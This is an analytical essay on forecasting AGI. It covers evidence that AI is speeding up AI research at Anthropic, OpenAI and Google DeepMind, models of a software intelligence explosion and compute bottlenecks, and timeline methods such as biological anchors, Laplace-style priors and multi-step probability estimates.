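### How much warning would a search give?

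METR's August survey listed six Millennium problems as still open and reported no sign of faster progress on the matrix multiplication exponent. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result less than four weeks later, and the new exponent followed in October. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of how long a simple answer can stay hidden. This makes it harder to accept his prediction that language models would be no more useful than a search engine for finding a new learning algorithm.

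Experts had failed to solve these problems for decades, but the final search for the Navier–Stokes proof took less than four days. People outside OpenAI learned of the search a week after it began. A similar search for a better learning algorithm could be as quick and as hard for outsiders to detect, if a test using little computing power could identify the right answer.

There may be no such test for AGI. OpenAI's 2024 budget for research and development compute, about $5 billion, would pay for 500,000 tests at $10,000 each, but only 50 at $100 million each. If an idea can be tested only in a large training run, agents will propose ideas far faster than anyone can test them. Agents may also use up the easy ideas first. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that research by autonomous agents can run into diminishing returns, so a laboratory still needs people after the agents have found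 what they can.

More compute would help even then, because laboratories could run more large tests each year. Better testing could bring a faster change. If researchers found a small experiment that reliably predicted how an idea would perform at full scale, a laboratory could suddenly test hundreds of thousands of ideas a year instead of dozens, with the chips it already had.

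## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI has very probably begun to speed up AI research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. Critics mostly accept that progress is faster, but some attribute much of the speed-up to extra chips for experiments. Further acceleration would have to wait for more hardware if these critics are right, but could happen on existing chips if METR is right.

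### When does the loop accelerate?

If AI could do all of a laboratory's research, each improvement in its software would give the laboratory more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, to make the next improvement. Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calls the runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort, which slows the loop.

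Which force wins depends on the returns to research, r: the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. On a fixed set of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so it takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long. If r is 1, the larger workforce exactly makes up for the harder problems. Ten doublings make a gain of about a thousandfold. If the first one took six months, the rest would go like this:

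| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | About 500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 20 months |

Forethought estimated that software efficiency was doubling every six months with human researchers, the midpoint between about eight months for training AI models and four for running them. Progress would start out faster in a fully automated laboratory, because it could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones.

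Forethought compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers to judge whether r is above 1. If efficiency quadruples while total research doubles, r is 2. Forethought concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

That conclusion depends heavily on the rate of software progress, which nobody knows well. If total research doubles every year, a threefold yearly gain in software gives an r of about 1.6, but the 1.57-fold gain that Patel and Han measured in small models gives only 0.65. The historical record also overstates the return to labour, because laboratories were buying more chips while they hired more people, and some of the progress came from running more experiments.

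### Do experiments hold the loop back?

Ryan Greenblatt's simple model of AI research, which comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, treats labour and chips separately:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To double the rate of progress, a laboratory needs 3.5 times the labour with the same compute, since 2^(1/0.55) is about 3.5. With the same labour, it needs 4.7 times the compute. If it increases both equally, it needs only twice as much of each.

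In this model, it is harder for progress to keep accelerating without more chips. Doubling the number of AI researchers would produce only 46% more useful research, so r, now measured for labour and compute together, would have to be above 1.8 instead of 1. But better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. Forethought thinks that gains in capability may have mattered more than gains in efficiency. If so, each doubling of efficiency could increase research more than doubling the workforce would.

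Greenblatt's formula also lets labour replace compute without limit. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in this formula. If σ is lower, researchers without more chips eventually run out of useful things to do, and even an infinite number of them could speed up progress only so far. With the same weight of 0.45 on compute, the limits are:

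| σ | Greatest possible speed-up on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times |
| 0.7 | 6.4 times |
| 0.8 | 24 times |
| 1 | No limit |

So a modest difference in σ can determine whether the loop stalls almost at once or could run for a long time. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. With their basic model, they estimated that labour could easily replace compute. With a second model, which accounted for realistic experiments needing more compute as the leading models grow, they estimated that labour could hardly replace compute at all. Data on four laboratories over ten years are not enough to choose between the two models.

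The second model would be the better guide if important ideas prove useful only in large training runs, as the transformer did. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so AI researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describes experts as disagreeing wildly about whether the loop would take off.

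### How much faster do AI researchers work?

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what this would mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI does nothing for the other half, their output rises by

8^0.5 = 2.8

times. This result is surprisingly stable. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether coding is a fairly good or fairly poor substitute for the rest of the job. In Greenblatt's formula, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive raise the pace of research by a factor of 1.77.

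Lines of code are a poor measure of output, though. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Researchers may also be producing code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa makes some allowance for this and estimates a factor of about 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

Asking people how much AI helps them is no more reliable. The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimate of the gain in the value of people's work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Anthropic's staff gave a median of 4 times in March 2026. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast.

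Anthropic was more cautious about the company as a whole. In April it said the speedup was well below twofold and was mostly in engineering rather than in judging what to research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at the feedback loop in a leading laboratory. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

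The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Different ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

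Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These models also make it much harder to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could argue this from the public models alone.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The best models' scores are also becoming less informative as they approach the maximum on more tests.

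METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers had seen signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration in the next year.

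Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said it was withholding information that could help competitors. Outsiders can examine the case for faster progress but have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

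Anthropic had reached nearly the same conclusion about speed. In an August report, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in an unpublished version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

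### Was Anthropic just catching up?

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, the writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor only in late 2025, and their new trend line looks as straight as OpenAI's. Anthropic may therefore have sped up once, as OpenAI did, but later, because it took longer to get the full benefit of reasoning training.

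This would explain why the speed-up looks smaller when METR includes other developers. It would also mean that Anthropic's progress had moved to a faster but steady rate, and that the progress was not speeding itself up. The timing fits this view poorly, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, months before its scores began to rise faster. But Anthropic may have needed those months to expand the training, and a year of noisy scores is too little evidence to tell. Most of METR's reasons for crediting AI instead are in the redacted evidence.

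### From doubled progress to a tenfold gain in labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

Progress in AI comes from training compute and software. Training compute did not start growing faster, so the speed-up had to come from software. If software used to provide half of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale), it now has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to provide two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

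Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and research compute stays on its previous trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Anthropic needs an ever larger gain in labour just to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months it needs a tenfold gain, meaning that AI helps as much as giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes. This helps far more than hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic employees have informally estimated their gain from internal models at about 12 times.

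The agreement between these two figures offers limited reassurance, because people have misjudged their own gains before and Cotra's calculation magnifies any error in the starting point. Suppose Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4, the figure METR gets when it includes other developers, and software had previously provided half the growth. Software would then be improving 1.8 times as fast, and labour would have to increase by a factor of only 3.2 at the start, rather than 9.

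The calculation also assumes that Anthropic's research compute did not start growing faster. METR ruled that out only for training compute.

### How much of the credit belongs to computing power?

Tadepalli (2026) starts from this gap in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so each additional chip becomes more valuable. In Greenblatt's model, a company that can buy more chips at a constant price should then double its research compute. Progress doubles, with labour providing 55% of the gain and compute 45% on a logarithmic scale.

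Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. This reduces AI's share to 44%, attributes 36% to research compute, and leaves 20% for other causes. The interviews fit this account fairly well. One Anthropic researcher told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

The main weakness is the assumption of a constant price. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and from paying customers, so each increase may cost more than the last. If costs climb steeply, the company would add less compute and AI's share of the credit would be larger. By Tadepalli's calculation, that share would reach METR's 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute. Chip rents rose only about 30% in early 2026, but a company that cannot find enough chips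 at the market price faces a cost above that price.

A lack of money probably didn't hold the leading AI companies back. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute for developing better models. This feedback loop through sales adds to the one through research.

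Kwa's estimate is also consistent with extra compute contributing to the speed-up. If researchers were 2.5 times as productive, labour alone would speed up software progress by a factor of about 1.7. Reaching Cotra's two to three times would require 1.5 to 3.8 times as much research compute as the old trend would have provided, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. But Kwa's figure covers only coding in the spring. By October, researchers with newer models and help on other tasks could have gained a good deal more.

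Part of the dispute is about how to divide credit between AI and compute. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the additional compute, reasoning that the compute was worth buying only because AI had made researchers more productive. In that case, METR's figure would reflect what set off the acceleration, and Tadepalli's what the company needed to carry it out.

Records of research compute over several years would help answer this question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, but this can't show whether the portion used for experiments has started growing faster. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track the distribution of compute and capital's share of research spending, and that governments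 collect such figures confidentially.

### Could progress keep accelerating on existing chips?

If automation produced nearly all of the speed-up, existing hardware might be enough for a much larger one. In Greenblatt's model, a tenfold gain in labour on fixed compute makes software progress 3.5 times as fast. If compute has to grow in step with labour, the company gets a tenfold speed-up only once it has ten times as many chips for research.

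A laboratory can get some of these chips by moving them from other work, but that supply would soon run out. OpenAI was using about half of its compute for research and training at the end of 2025, so even if it stopped serving customers, it could only roughly double its research compute, which would speed up software progress by 37%. Any further increase would require new chips and data centres.

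In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's 2025 study, says he now expects full automation of AI research sooner, because AI is already better at research than he had thought and is improving faster. He has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating on fixed compute, and he thinks the evidence does not yet settle the question. Even if progress did not keep accelerating, he expects full automation would make it two or three times as fast.

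Davidson argues that Anthropic's speed-up rules out the strongest kind of compute bottleneck, because labour grew faster and compute did not. The table of limits above gives this some support, because with σ at 0.5, even infinite labour could not speed up software progress by a factor of 2.5. But if Tadepalli is right that research compute grew faster too, Anthropic has not yet tested that bottleneck. Davidson accepts that a weaker bottleneck could still appear later.

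Automating AI research doesn't remove the need for chips, because the AI systems doing the research run on them. A company has to divide its compute between running these systems and running their experiments.

The two explanations also lead to different policies. If research compute provides much of the speed-up, a legal limit on it would slow the loop directly, as Tadepalli argues, and the slower growth in chip supply expected later this decade would slow it as well. If AI labour provides nearly all of the speed-up, a limit on compute would still help but would leave more room for progress through software. Outsiders can see new data centres years in advance, but they might learn of a software speed-up inside one company only if the company let someone inspect it.

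Anthropic's safety policy depends on the same distinction. Its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

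### What do OpenAI and Google DeepMind report?

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete, without help, the research tasks they are given. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The October rate ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

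These figures show rapid progress in automation, but research doesn't necessarily speed up by the same amount. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and the remaining work can limit the overall pace. If AI made half of a researcher's job instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, the researcher's output would only double.

OpenAI's median researcher also used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000 a year, so the company is already putting a great deal of computing power into research labour. (It costs OpenAI less than the list price to run its own models.)

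In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

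Google DeepMind's measured rate of progress is the clearest evidence against an industry-wide acceleration, and it shows that a laboratory can have AI write most of its code without improving its models any faster. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Progress may have sped up in the weeks between the measurement and the interview, or he may have been counting any use of AI in building the next model, which can be important without raising the rate of progress. The measured rate should count for more until Google DeepMind publishes newer figures, because an interview is weaker evidence than an index the company had tracked over time.

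## How do forecasts allow for a breakthrough?

A forecaster who takes breakthroughs seriously has to give them a probability, even though nobody can predict when someone will have a missing idea. One method is to estimate how much computing power AGI might need, with an uncertainty range of many orders of magnitude, and work out when developers could afford each amount in that range. The forecaster then treats new ideas as reductions in the amount needed.

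### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so she used biology to mark out the plausible amounts. Her main estimate multiplies three numbers:

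training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the FLOP that the model uses for each second of its experience. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for cruder designs. D is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model and comes to about 22 trillion. H is the effective horizon: how many seconds of experience the model needs for each example before it can tell how well it did. (METR's time horizon is different, because it measures the tasks that a finished model can complete.) If H is 32 seconds, training takes

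10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that writes code can find out within seconds whether its program runs, but a model that has to learn how to master new subjects might work for months before it knows whether it succeeded. She therefore treated short, medium and long horizons separately, and added three other anchors:

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Probability |
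|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The model learns nearly as efficiently as a child | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback comes within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has about as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback takes months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
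| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation that animals' nervous systems did on the way to humans | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes even more than evolution did | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, with nervous systems as simple as a tiny worm's. At 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal, they would have performed 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

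Cotra then projected how much companies would spend on a training run and how much compute each dollar would buy. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that training it requires no more compute than companies could afford by then. *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In a step especially relevant to breakthroughs, Cotra gave almost no probability to compute requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. This adjustment removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime anchor. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* objects that nobody yet knows how the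 brain's algorithm works, so companies' failure to use it is little evidence of how much compute it needs.

This objection doesn't refute Cotra's estimate, because the estimate covers only the methods of 2020. She expected later ideas to lower the computing requirement, possibly below 10²³ FLOP. Her forecast of software progress therefore has to account for any breakthrough. In the steady part of that forecast, she assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and capped the total reduction at between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold.

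In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra brought her median forward to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She now thought that AI that could automate most AI research would be enough, since it would soon help produce the remaining capabilities. Such an AI could learn mainly from tasks with quick feedback, which favours the short horizon. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much compute a dollar bought in 2020.

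### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that this method cannot work, however carefully it is applied. The date of AGI, he said, depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first, so they cannot tell when the rising amount of available hardware will reach the falling amount required to make AGI possible.

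Yudkowsky thinks the brain's computing power doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, because an AGI will use computation in a very different way. He compares computation with energy, arguing that nobody would predict AGI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, the power the brain uses.

Methods can also change radically in a few years. In 2007 the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 separate models. Researchers had no standard way to use more compute to build a single better model, and networks with many layers barely worked. Anyone who had estimated the cost of AGI then would have based the estimate on methods that were soon replaced.

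He also argued that such estimates are usually too high. Someone who knows no better method than repeating evolution will estimate roughly 10⁴³ operations. The discovery of gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights a little at a time, made a far smaller estimate possible. Knowledge is seldom lost, so the next revision will probably lower the estimate again.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay as an imaginary dialogue, in which Open Philanthropy raises a good objection. If the biological estimate gives no information about the compute AGI needs, he can't also know that it is too high. He conceded that this was partly fair and split his claim in two, saying that the anchors give very little information about dates and, separately, that his own view of AI led him to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did.

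### What did later events show?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of compute, but they expected software to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved threefold. With the measured values, Davidson's version of the model gives AGI in 2030.

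Forecasts depend heavily on how fast training compute grows. GPT-3's training run used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 orders of magnitude below the median for the medium-horizon anchor. By a rough calculation, closing that gap takes 20 years if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and less than 11 years if it grows 10.7-fold a year.

Cotra said she spent the least time on software progress. Her main source was a set of image recognition experiments, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at an ability that nobody has built yet. The argument was reasonable, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction.

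Yudkowsky's prediction about language models was also wrong. He suspected that a much larger GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3, behaving "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, and they are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. The retrospective does credit his broader argument that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better, so the 2050s were too late for a central estimate.

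The revised date of 2030 doesn't prove the anchors right, because AGI has not arrived and nobody knows how much compute it will take. Correcting a few growth rates also moved the forecast by about twenty years, which gives Yudkowsky's complaint some support. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn put transformative AI most likely between 2025 and 2040. He thought the model was overconfident because it treated such rates as single numbers. A range of values would have given early arrival more weight without anyone having to name the idea that would cause it.

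### Fast growth concentrates the chance

If a forecast spreads probability over orders of magnitude of compute, faster growth in compute raises the chance of reaching AGI in a given year, whether or not the forecast uses Cotra's anchors. Suppose AGI needs between 10²⁷ and 10³⁹ FLOP, and each of the 12 orders of magnitude is equally likely to contain the threshold. If compute grows fivefold a year, it covers 0.7 orders of magnitude annually, so each year has a 5.8% chance of crossing the threshold. If growth falls to 1.49-fold, the rate at which chips are getting cheaper, compute covers only 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, and the chance falls to 1.4%.

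Six years of fast growth would give a 35% chance of AGI. After a slowdown, adding another 35% would take 24 years. So if compute can't keep growing at its present rate, AGI is unusually likely in the years before growth slows, and a forecaster who spreads the chance evenly over the coming decades underestimates it for those years.

Cotra's 2022 figures imply that the probability of transformative AI having arrived rises by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only 1 point a year over the following decade. Some readers thought this drop too steep. Someone replied that spending on training can rise quickly while it is low, but not once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. One reader accepted this but pointed out that nobody knows when the slowdown will come. Averaging over the possible years gives a more gradual decline.

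Software progress also narrows the difference between the rates before and after the slowdown. If better algorithms triple effective compute each year, it covers 9.8% of the range annually before the slowdown and 5.4% after it. The 5.4% figure is probably too high, because a slowdown in compute also means researchers can run fewer experiments to improve algorithms.

### How much time does a breakthrough save?

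If the largest training run uses C FLOP, AGI needs R, and training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

ln(R/C) ÷ ln g

years. An idea that divides R by G shortens the wait by

ln G ÷ ln g

years. For example:

| Gain from the idea | Years saved at 5-fold growth | Years saved at 1.49-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 100-fold | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| 10,000-fold | 5.7 | 23 |

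An idea that brings a tenfold improvement saves only 17 months of compute growth while that growth is fast, but nearly six years once it has slowed. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should therefore expect the timing of AGI to depend more on ideas and less on data centres.

A breakthrough can't save more time than is left. If AGI is three years away on the present trend, even a 10,000-fold gain saves at most three years.

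### Adding a yearly chance of a breakthrough

Now suppose a steady forecast says that AGI will arrive in exactly 14 years. As an illustration, add a 5% chance each year that a breakthrough brings it at once. The chance of AGI within five years is then

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

where the steady forecast gave zero. But the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, moves only from 14 years to 13.5. Somebody who asked both forecasters for their median would hardly notice that they disagreed.

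| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | Chance of AGI within 5 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 years |
| 1% | 5% | 14 years |
| 2% | 10% | 14 years |
| 5% | 23% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 41% | 6.6 years |

A real forecast spreads its probability over a range of arrival dates. If the steady forecast already gave a 10% chance of transformative AI within five years, an independent 5% yearly chance of a breakthrough would raise that to 30%.

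The 5% is hard to justify from history. Sempere's guesses for AI add only about 3 percentage points over five years, though they concern very large jumps, and AGI might not need one that large.

The breakthrough needed also gets smaller as computing power grows. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 14-year wait corresponds to a shortfall of 5¹⁴, so an idea that ended the wait today would have to cut the compute needed about six-billion-fold. After five years, a two-million-fold cut would be enough, and after ten years, a 625-fold cut. If large gains are rarer than small ones, the yearly chance of a sufficient breakthrough should start well below 5% and rise as hardware accumulates. A constant 5% therefore overstates the danger in the next few years relative to later ones.

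That correction assumes that a new method builds on the present one. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would not build on present methods, and he expects it to need so little compute that its arrival hardly depends on further hardware growth.

### Would this count breakthroughs twice?

Someone who trusts the trend will reply that it already includes past breakthroughs, so a separate yearly chance counts them twice.

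The reply is right about the average. Suppose software has improved threefold a year, or 243-fold over five years, including one tenfold breakthrough. Without the breakthrough, the gain would have been 24-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. A forecaster who keeps the threefold rate and adds another tenfold breakthrough every five years counts such breakthroughs twice.

The correct method is to lower the steady rate to 1.9-fold a year and give each year a 20% chance of a tenfold breakthrough. The expected number of breakthroughs in five years is still one, but there is a 33% chance of none, with a gain of only 24-fold, and a 26% chance of two or more, with a gain of at least 2,430-fold. This method keeps the middle of the forecast about the same and makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

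The reply fails when the trend measures only how efficiently people can do things that older methods could already do. Yudkowsky tested Cotra's rate of software progress against history. If the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years, methods from before the transformer should have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with only about twice its compute. Methods from 2006 should have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program from a decade later.

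Later measurements support him on language models. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves that imply an LSTM would need roughly 600 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10²¹ FLOP, about the scale of GPT-2. That is a long extrapolation, but the true multiple is very unlikely to be as low as two. Even the faster rate of threefold a year would allow only a ninefold gain between 2017 and 2019. In 2006, researchers could not reliably train networks deep enough for Go, so more compute might not have helped them at all.

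It also fails if the next idea is much larger than those in the record, or comes from a field that contributed little to the record, such as neuroscience. In a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger asked why the claim that innovations almost always have a low impact should count against such an idea. He could not see why the history of other inventions should look any different depending on whether there is an algorithm that can do scientific reasoning at a human level without enormous compute.

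History is still some evidence of how often people find such algorithms. Decades of research have produced none, and most new methods bring modest gains. The reply is therefore strong for the kind of improvements to language models that laboratories find every year, but much weaker for a different way of learning.

### Starting from the age of the field

Davidson tried in 2021 to set a probability without saying anything about how AGI would work. His report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far. If p is the chance of success in the first year and n is the number of years that have failed, the chance of success in the next year is

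1 ÷ (1/p + n)

With p equal to one half, this is the rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If we count from 1956, when the field got its name, and start the forecast at the end of 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought one half was far too high for such an ambitious goal and preferred about 1 in 300, which gives 4%.

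Davidson also tried counting attempts by research effort or compute instead of by years. If each 1% increase in compute is one attempt, a year of fivefold growth contains 162 attempts, while a year of 1.49-fold growth contains only 40. Fast growth again concentrates the chance of a breakthrough in the years before a slowdown. After combining the different versions, his central estimate was an 8% chance by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

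This method covers breakthroughs of every kind, since success by any route counts. The usual criticism is that it leaves out nearly everything people know about AI. When it counts in years, it gives the same answer whether the best programs of the day can barely play draughts or help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Each year without AGI lowers the chance for the next one, however close the field has come. The result also depends heavily on p, with a value of 1 in 100 giving a 9% chance of AGI by 2036 and 1 in 1,000 giving 1.5%.

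Davidson meant the estimate as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, and it is reasonable in that role. It shows that someone who knew only how old the field is and how ambitious its goal is should not have put the chance near zero. By late 2026 there is so much direct evidence about AI that the starting point should have little influence.

### Multiplying the steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a far lower figure in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023). They listed ten things that they thought all had to happen by 2043, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

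| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry massively expands the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
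| Caution or delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product is 0.4%.

The standard criticism is what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event looks improbable if you divide it into enough steps and give each a moderate probability. Ten steps at 90% each have a combined probability of about 35%, and ten at 70% each have less than 3%. People also find it hard to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier steps had succeeded, so they set the later probabilities too low, even when they try to allow for this.

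Breakthroughs make the problem worse because one discovery can complete several steps at once. An efficient learning algorithm might supply the missing method, let AGIs learn quickly and make them cheap to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's probabilities for the first three steps multiply to 3.8%. If someone expected one idea to complete all three and put the joint probability at 30%, the final estimate would rise from 0.4% to 3%.

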